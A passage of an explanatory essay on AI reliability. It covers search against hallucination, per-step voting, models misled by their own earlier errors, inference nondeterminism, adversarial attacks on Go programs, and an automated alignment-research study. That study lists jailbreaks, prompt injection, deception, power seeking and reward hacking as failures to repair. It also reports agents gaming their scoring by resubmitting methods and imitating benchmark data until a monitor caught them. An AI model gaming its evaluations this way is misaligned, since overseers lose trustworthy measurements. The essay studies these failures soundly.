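A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday, but it may be able to look it up. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 49% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 gets 95.1% with web search. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, so this is close to the maximum. For short facts that are on the web, search therefore removes most of the errors that come from gaps in the training data.

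Fan and colleagues designed Halluhard to be harder. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then checks whether each source exists and whether its full text supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it.

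Search was much better at preventing invented sources than unsupported claims. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 with search still had rates of 29.5% for unsupported content and 7% for invented sources. The Decoder gives corresponding rates of 51.6% and 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If both of Opus 4.5's rates cover the same claims, at least 22.5% of its claims with search cited a real source that did not support them, about three times the share that cited an invented source.

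The remaining errors are also harder to catch. Checking that a source exists is quick, but checking that it supports a claim requires reading it. Two postgraduates who checked the judge's work spent around ten hours on slightly more than 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim.

A company could use an automatic judge to filter answers before users see them. Fan and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the two postgraduates on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 88% of supported claims and 88% of unsupported ones, and a model produces 1,000 claims, of which 295 are unsupported. The filter would let through about 35 unsupported claims and 620 supported ones, cutting the unsupported share from 29.5% to about 5%, but it would also remove about 85 supported claims. People who hold this view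 have this kind of gain in mind, where two unreliable models together do much better than one. The gain depends on the judge not making the same mistakes as the first model.

### Voting on each step

Search doesn't help a model that slips on a step it can usually do. Repetition can. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, the job has 100 steps, and one wrong step spoils it. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose the agent answers each step three times and the system takes the majority. If the answers are independent, then

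chance that the vote is right = 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

and 0.9997^100 is about 97%. The same model now finishes the job nearly every time, at three times the cost.

Voting at each step matters a lot, because if three agents each did the whole job before voting, at least two would reach the right result only about 30% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the steps. In the table below, the agent always makes an average of one error per 100 steps, but the errors are increasingly concentrated. (If the wrong answers to a step differed from each other, some other rule would have to break the tie. The table counts these cases as failures.)

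| Where the agent fails | Job succeeds without voting | With a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on all 100 steps | 37% | 97% |
| 10% of the time on ten steps | 35% | 75% |
| 25% of the time on four steps | 32% | 51% |
| 50% of the time on two steps | 25% | 25% |
| Every time on one step | 0% | 0% |

Voting can lower accuracy on a step that the agent gets right less than half the time. If the agent is right 40% of the time, at least two of three answers will be right only 35% of the time. An operator who knows only that the agent is 99% accurate cannot tell which row applies.

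### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took voting to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked leading reasoning models of the time to write out the whole solution, the success rate dropped to zero after five or six disks.

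Meyerson and colleagues made a separate request to a model for every move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was not trained to reason before answering. Each request contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return one move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins is

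1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the lead required. If p is 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives the wrong move about once in a million, which would leave a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of three gives the wrong move about once in a billion and raises the chance of solving the puzzle to 99.9%. Each additional vote divides the error rate by about a thousand, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

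The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs of confusion. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The system completed the puzzle without a single wrong move.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The moves were small and similar, and each depended only on the current position and the previous move. Software could count the votes because two correct answers match exactly. The researchers knew the correct answer to every step and could measure error rates on a sample before they paid for the full run. Most importantly, the errors were nearly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times.

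Even so, one step came close to a systematic failure. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In sample answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but if the misreading had been more common than the correct reading, the wrong move would probably have won and spoiled the entire run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make the same error less likely to recur.

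Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They wanted to test whether language models can carry out a very long task, and it remains unclear how many useful tasks divide into steps like these. Two lawyers can draft the same clause correctly in different words, so software could not choose between drafts by counting identical answers. In a preliminary test, the researchers let agents divide up the work themselves and vote on how to do it. The system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% success. These results are encouraging, but multiplication, unlike legal drafting, has only one right answer.

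### When a model's own mistakes mislead it

The Hanoi system left the model's earlier answers out of each request, except for the previous move and the position it led to. Most agents and chatbots instead read the whole history before each new step. Sinha and colleagues found that reading this history can make them perform worse.

They changed their adding task so that the model received one word at a time and had to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had more than a 50% chance of having made a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns was falling too.

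Long conversations could be harder in general, or the model's past mistakes could be causing new ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured how often the model handled turn 100 correctly. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

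Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and that another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a long series of wrong answers.

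They tested several possible remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger model | It coped better with a long history, but not with errors in the history |
| Tell the model to recheck its earlier total | Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved |
| Take a majority vote at each turn | Small improvement |
| Show the model only the most recent turns | Large improvement |
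| Use a model trained to reason before answering | Accuracy stayed stable, even if every earlier answer was wrong |

Voting may have helped less than in the Hanoi puzzle because every vote was based on the same flawed history, so the votes could all be wrong at once. Cutting the history worked because the latest total contained everything the model needed. An agent repairing a large program may need to refer to a decision made hours earlier, so its designers would have to choose what to keep.

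Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. They warn that whether a step in such a task is correct is often a matter of opinion. Some further evidence comes from Halluhard, where between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, according to The Decoder. In programming conversations, however, hallucinations became rarer in later turns, perhaps because the questions became narrower.

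### Unclear instructions and unstable plans

An agent can also behave inconsistently because the task is ambiguous, or because it chooses a different plan each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested remedies for both problems on desktop computer tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in all three attempts.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
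| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Original instructions, up to five retries | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| The same, with feedback on what went wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
| The same, after revising the plan once | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions worked slightly better than up to five retries without an explanation. Kimi gained much more from retries. All three did best, or nearly best, when a simulated user told them after each failed attempt how their work differed from what the task required. This suggests that some apparent unreliability comes from missing information, which an agent could get by asking.

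The remedy for unstable plans was less dependable. The researchers ran each task several times, had a model identify what had worked and what had failed, and gave the resulting plan to the agent for its next runs. GPT-5 and Kimi improved, but Claude got worse, and revising its plan only restored roughly its original performance. The researchers suspect that the feedback on Claude's earlier runs was incomplete because Claude often does tasks by writing code, whose effects don't always appear on the screen.

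All these gains are probably larger than a company would see in practice, because the simulated user had information from the grading process and the planning method relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded. A real user might not notice that the agent had saved a spreadsheet in the wrong format, and nobody would then tell it to try again.

The agents were also sensitive to cosmetic changes that the researchers made to the desktop between runs. Claude's score fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, though this could be chance, and Kimi's hardly changed. A fixed plan could make this problem worse if it relies on details of the screen that later change.

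### Why identical requests can get different answers

Some variation between runs comes from the computers that run the model. Even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most likely token, identical requests often get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A small difference of this kind can change a whole answer:

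1. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is.
2. To save time, the software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. The numbers for a given request therefore get added in a different order when the server is busy, and the results differ very slightly.
4. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one comes first.
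5. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, although the company had put little effort into making it fast.

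Retraining does not fix this fault, because the new model would run on the same servers. But training could make the fault matter less. A tiny rounding difference changes an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied, so rounding would rarely affect the choice if training made the right token much more likely than the wrong one.

Identical answers can still be wrong. Even after Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both kinds of randomness, OpenCUA, one of their smaller agents, had an average success rate of 25.9% but completed only 18% of tasks all three times. Repeatability is more useful for finding faults, because an engineer can reproduce a failure exactly and then change one thing at a time.

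### When training takes over the job

A common reply to this view is that such aids are temporary, because developers later train models to do the same thing without them. Reasoning is the clearest example. People once had to tell a model to think step by step, but developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to do so by default.

Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason can work better than instructing it to. Models that reasoned only because they were prompted to were still misled by their earlier mistakes. When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning from the conversation, these models stopped reasoning altogether. The Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning kept reasoning, and their past mistakes no longer affected them.

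But the training may not explain all of the improvement. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may have done better because the software deleted their earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh. The second explanation partly concerns system design, and the experiment doesn't show which effect was larger.

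Training also depends on the system around the model. Thinking Machines Lab found that small numerical differences between the software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains it could ruin reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the model's rewards collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company either made the two calculations identical or corrected for the difference mathematically.

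Training cannot replace everything the system around a model provides. It cannot give the model the current contents of a customer's account, so the model has to look them up, although training can make it better at searching and at reading what it finds. A model that learns to check its own work may still repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so a separate check can remain useful. A refund limit protects a company only if it is enforced outside the model, where nothing the model writes can change it.

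## Do gains from training reach cases nobody tested?

On most of the six views, training the expense assistant not to trust confident employees should help it do better on claims like those in training. The views differ on claims nobody thought to include. If the assistant now weighs the evidence differently, it should also resist a confident supplier or a confidently worded note in a spreadsheet. If it has only learned what a bad claim looks like in a chat, its developer will need to train it again for every new setting.

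Nobody can train a model on every case, so training can make models dependable only if the gains carry over to cases outside the training data. Sceptics expect gains only on cases close to those in the training data. People who rely on checks around the model also need to know which cases a repair covers, so they can decide where to put the checks.

Untested cases vary in how closely they resemble the tested ones. A new claim from the same company is similar, differing about as much as the four prompts in a family in Humanity's First Exam differ from each other. The same claim in another format is less similar, and a claim designed to fool the assistant is even less so. Experiments on this question often seem to conflict because they test cases with different degrees of similarity.

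### Image classifiers and damaged photographs

Researchers studied the problem in image classifiers before chatbots became common. A classifier that labels clean photographs well can fail when a picture contains blur, snow or camera noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard set of images with these distortions.

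*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that when classifiers were trained on images with one type of artificial corruption, or one set of types, the gains did not transfer well to other types. Classifiers that were robust to artificial corruption were also no more robust to real changes in photographs.

*Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) found that adversarial training, which uses small changes calculated to fool the classifier, lowered accuracy on naturally distorted images. Training on elastic distortions helped against nearly every other kind of distortion the researchers tried. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reported slightly better results for adversarial training, whose benefits carried over somewhat when the categories were broad but not when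 they required fine distinctions.

In a clear counterexample, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that training with simple random noise worked surprisingly well against unseen corruptions if the noise was carefully tuned. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) suggests that both results can be true because the gain depends on how similar the training distortions are to those in the test. An improvement on any fixed set of corruptions may therefore not extend to very different ones.

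These classifiers are now outdated, but Chua and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a language model to ignore misleading cues. The training helped much more against the kind of cue used in training than against other kinds.

### Methods designed for distribution shift

Other researchers changed the training method instead of adding examples. Many of their methods use data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and favour patterns that hold in all of them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of the specialised methods.

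They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final version of the model. Choosing the version that scores best on the unseen cases would weaken the test, as it would with private benchmarks.

Later work has found at least one exception, on a dataset of coloured digits. In two groups of images, the colour usually indicates the right label, while in a third it usually indicates the wrong one. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training averaged 52.7% accuracy across the three groups, and that 13 earlier specialised methods each averaged between 53.0% and 54.9%. The paper's own method averaged 65.4%.

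All of that gain came from the third group, where the new method scored 59.9% and ordinary training 21.1%. With two possible labels, random guessing would score about 50%, so the ordinary model was evidently following the colour. The new method is an improvement on this dataset, but researchers built the dataset around a single known shortcut, as Jain and colleagues did in their letter-counting experiment.

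*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the more general problem underspecification. Training is underspecified if many different models would fit the data and score equally well on the held-out test. The developer gets one of these models more or less by chance, and models with equal scores can behave differently in use. The language models that Faghih and colleagues paired by average score are a similar case, although they differed in design as well as in chance details of training.

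### Go programs and opponents that adapt

A generally weak opponent program beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games by steering it into a type of position that it evaluated incorrectly. Amateurs easily learn to handle these positions. Go had seemed a favourable case for a fix that also covers untested attacks, because the best programs play far better than people, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and a program can resist attack without playing worse.

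*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the dangerous positions to KataGo's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which one program looked for weaknesses and the other learned to defend against them. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network.

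Defensive training worked well against the attacks it included. After nine rounds, the defended program lost a few percent of its games against earlier attackers. But a newly trained attacker beat it in 81% of games, though training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. This attacker won 4% of games when the program could search further ahead, but another attacker won 42% at the highest search setting. The defences therefore made new attacks take more computing power but did not prevent them. The program with the different network also lost to a new attacker.

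Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old weakness. They looked much alike to a person, but learning to resist one did not prepare the program for the next. The researchers patched a different, simpler weakness by hand, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later made a Go program more resistant to attack by changing its design. They combined a network that is good at local patterns with one that relates distant parts of the board, and trained it on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from the earlier attacks, the chance of a successful attack was 70% with a conventional network and 24% with the combined one. The gain probably reflects a more general ability, since the training used ordinary games. But the 24 games were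 fixed, and Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is much easier to resist than an opponent that adapts.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) used a similar contest to train a language model against an attacker that was learning at the same time, then tested the model with established attack methods. These attacks succeeded much less often than before, but some still worked. The advantage over other defences was greatest for attacks written in readable language, the kind the training had concentrated on.

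These attackers were all searching for failures, so a repair that fails this kind of test may still work in nearly all the cases ordinary users bring.

### Automated repairs of ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested repairs on a much wider range of failures. They had AI agents invent training methods for ten of them. (Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals.)

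The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and received the scores. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results. They were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model.

| Failure | What counted as a failure | What was new in the held-out test |
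|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | New questions, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert action for needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows is false | A new reason to deceive |
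| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information inappropriately | A different privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | A choice between points and ethics in a game |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

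Sycophancy, hallucination and concealing uncertainty are reliability failures, while most of the others concern harm or misuse. The hallucination tests gave the model a source to work from, so they did not test whether it invents facts when answering from memory.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each one was

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

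and the overall score was the geometric mean of these values. If a method closed 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score would be the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 32%. If it made no progress on one of them, its overall score would be zero, however well it did on the others. This discouraged methods that fixed only one form of a failure.

### How much of the improvement carried over

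Chen and colleagues tested in three ways whether the gains carried over. For each failure, they hid from the agents one benchmark that had to involve the same underlying cause in different material. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, while a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Finally, they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

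The leading method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on the larger models and improved nearly all the audit results. These findings are good evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that training only teaches a model to pass the test. They meet level 3 of the five levels of success and go some way towards level 4.

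The improvement could be considerably smaller in new cases, though. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they were meant to improve. For deception, they closed 82% of the gap in the main run, but the score in three-turn audits fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, where 1 is the best possible score, closing about 28% of the gap. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, closing about 86%.

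A higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour in the audits either. On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the benchmarks offered nothing more to learn or that the small models could not improve further.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and its best method used only about 2,400 examples. This shows that the approach can work on a very capable model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri audit score itself, so the audit was not an independent test.

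### Narrow and broad targets

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that tried to improve only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it targeted. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark. On a third, the model got worse and the gap widened by 11.9%.

The researchers repeated this with three teams of agents working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap in the three teams. When the researchers tried each team's best method on three benchmarks it had not targeted, the average change was close to zero. The large improvements on the teams' own benchmarks therefore came from patches that did not generally carry over to others.

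The same small models and the same kind of agent showed general gains when trained with several targets, but almost none when trained with only one. Broad targets therefore seem to matter a great deal, at least for these two failures.

Adding more varied training data did not have the same effect. In an experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could do and compared the best results. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed.

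| What the agents could use | Feedback on users' work | Personal conflicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples from public data | 41.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Supervised examples from any permitted source | 37.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 61.9 | 12.9 | 18.7 |
| Any permitted method | 67.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 |

Learning from examples made the model's feedback much less flattering but barely changed how it responded to people's accounts of their conflicts. The model improved on both when the agents could also train it to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The best method also adjusted the copy's internal activity to make its answers less sycophantic before the model learned from them.

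The overall figure also includes a third test, which measures whether the user's opinion sways a factual answer. The geometric mean implies that even the best method closed only about 8% of the gap there. A repair can work well on one form of sycophancy and hardly affect another, even though they may look like the same failure to a user.

Each row comes from a single run with one small model. Because the agents were trying to improve results on all three tests, the table shows which forms of sycophancy the training could reduce, but not whether training against one form alone would also reduce another.

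### What the repairs cost

To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues gave every repaired model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 requests with checkable instructions, such as a required format. They rejected a method if the repaired model's confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

With 200 requests, a model's ability to follow instructions could fall by about 11 points without this check triggering a rejection. It fell for all ten winning methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, including the hallucination repair. Any one of these falls could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. A company that bought the hallucination repair might get fewer unsupported claims but more answers in the wrong format.

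*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the paper, states in its results section that the selected methods preserved general capability. In the later version, the researchers wrote "largely preserves" and dropped "Reliably" from the title.

In two further experiments, each lasting a week, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful or misleading behaviour at once in larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. About a third of attempts on the smaller model, and well over half on the larger, improved all ten. So reducing one failure does not have to make another worse, at least if developers measure both.

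The main drawback was unnecessary refusals. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers rejected 73 attempts, 69 of which failed the check for unnecessary refusals. Without that check, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful.

### The comparison with human researchers

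Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas. They had up to eight hours to describe a method, which the research team then implemented and scored. The agents saw their scores after every attempt and could try again. Their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so they also had more chances to benefit from a lucky measurement.

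The size of the automated method's advantage over human researchers depends on which results are compared. On deception, the automated method closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. But Anthropic says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources. The comparison mainly shows that cheap, repeated trials are useful when a benchmark can score them.

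Repeated trials also create opportunities to cheat. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, and in ten, an agent made training data that imitated the benchmark. None of the 39 became a winning method.

### A test that could settle the question

For a convincing test, a developer would first name the failure, describe the repair and finalize the model, all before anyone saw the new results. Chen and colleagues did part of this by making their agents write up each method before training began. For the expense assistant, the developer would also have to say which cases the repair should cover. A claim that it covers confident employees in chats is much easier to support than one that it covers misplaced confidence in general.

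People outside the company would then write the new cases, some close to the training data and others increasingly far from it. Using outsiders matters because Chen and colleagues chose the hidden benchmarks themselves and used a Claude model to conduct and judge the audits. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives another reason for outside testing: when agents optimise their work to pass review, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

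The testers would need to run the same cases on the model from before the repair, and run each one several times to separate random failures from systematic ones.

Testers would also have to check whether the assistant now rejects valid claims or does worse on unrelated work. Detecting a fall of three points instead of twelve, in a check like the one on instruction-following, would take about 16 times as many requests, or 3,200 instead of 200.

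If the assistant did nearly as well on distant cases as on near ones, with no comparable loss elsewhere, it would be hard to call the repair a patch. If its advantage disappeared when claims came in a spreadsheet instead of a chat, the sceptics would be right about that repair. Many repairs would probably fall between these two results, and the developer would then know which claims a person still needs to check. If employees have a reason to cheat, the testers should also measure how much effort finding a new claim that fools the assistant takes, as Tseng and colleagues did for Go.

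## How anyone could know that a failure is gone

Even if the expense assistant passes a test like that without a single mistake, the failure may still be there. It may be too rare for the test to catch, the assistant may have been able to pass those test cases even without the training, or it may behave differently in a test than at work. Good evidence has to rule out all three, and some are much harder to rule out than others.

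### How much a clean run proves

If a system fails each trial with probability p, and trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, so passing 100 is poor evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Its chance of passing 300 in a row is only about 5%.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set the chance of that run to 5% and solve for p:

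(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test.

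| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 544 | 0.55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts. A model that answered all of them correctly could still fail on about one in 180 similar questions. A service that handled a million such questions a day might then get about 5,500 wrong.

Even that bound assumes 544 independent trials, and the prompts come in families of four. If a systematic failure usually affects a whole family, the test has closer to 136 independent trials, which gives a bound of 2.2%. Running each prompt four times only helps detect random failures, so the 0.14% bound that 2,176 attempts would seem to give doesn't apply to systematic ones.

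A test with a few failures can still put a bound on the failure rate, but it needs more trials to reach the same bound as a test with none. With one failure in n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

### The targets that safety engineers use

Other industries set much lower limits on failure rates than any chatbot benchmark could confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for safety equipment, which they give as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Testing for the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

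Engineers therefore can't rely on testing the whole system, but they can combine what they know about its parts. If two braking systems each fail once in 100,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail at once in one of every ten billion uses. This calculation is much harder to defend for language models. Two copies of the same model may well misread the same receipt, so their failures can't be assumed to be independent. Nor does anyone have a list of a model's parts, with known failure rates, that they could use to calculate how often it will invent a fact.

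### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because their failures are serious, outsiders can count many of them, and human drivers provide a benchmark. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

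That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Having a reasonable chance of proving that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

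Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, nearly the distance required in the easiest case. At the national death rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over those miles. But the mileage does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

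Waymo's driving record does support strong conclusions about more common crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Chance could have affected such a small count, but even a cautious upper bound on Waymo's rate of serious crashes, 0.03 per million miles, is far below the human rate of 0.21.

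The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists a reduction of 100% for each. The table shows the results of applying the rule of three to each city.

| | Miles driven | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
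| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there. The evidence from Austin is borderline. The Atlanta record is just as clean, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a fair chance of matching it.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the regulator, and anyone can download the data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study from the insurance industry research institute IIHS, also found fewer crashes, with a 68% reduction over about 50 million driverless miles. The study estimated which crashes were serious enough for a police report, so its figure includes many minor collisions and should not be expected to match Waymo's injury figures.

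Waymo also combines the results of every version of its software and hardware. This is a sensible way to measure the service's overall effect on road safety, but it is less informative about the version on the road today. If the fleet drove five million miles a week, a new version would take 55 weeks to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have changed it again by then.

### A recall that may not have worked

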